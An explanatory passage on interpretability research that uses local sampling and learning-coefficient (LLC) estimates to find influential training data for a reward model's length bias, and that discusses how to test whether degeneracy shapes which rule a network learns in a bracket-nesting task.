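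Unlike the earlier patterning experiments, this study included a control in which the weights depended only on the difference in length between the two answers. These weights overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on the hard part than on the easy one, and did much more damage on the other benchmark. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond length. They also helped to explain a side effect, a 44-point fall in accuracy on easy questions about safety that the model should answer. The researchers traced much of the fall to a small group of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation.

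### Whether degeneracy causes structure to form

The reward-model study is the strongest evidence that local sampling can identify influential training data, but its targets were benchmark losses, not LLCs. The data weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. If the same data weights work in networks with different loss landscapes, much of what they capture is probably a property of the data.

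The bracket experiment comes closer to testing degeneracy because it targeted the LLC. But the new data changed both the LLCs and what the networks could learn from the examples, so the LLCs could have changed as a by-product, without affecting which rule the networks learned. Earlier doubts about whether samplers stay near the trained weights also apply to these LLC estimates.

A direct test would keep the data fixed and change only how the network represents one of the solutions. Lau and colleagues' example of a lookup table with a lower LLC than a simple function shows that this is possible. In the bracket task, researchers could try to redesign the network so that the nesting rule had a lower LLC but still gave the same answers, then count how many new networks learned it. They would also have to check that the redesign had not simply made the rule faster for gradient descent to learn.
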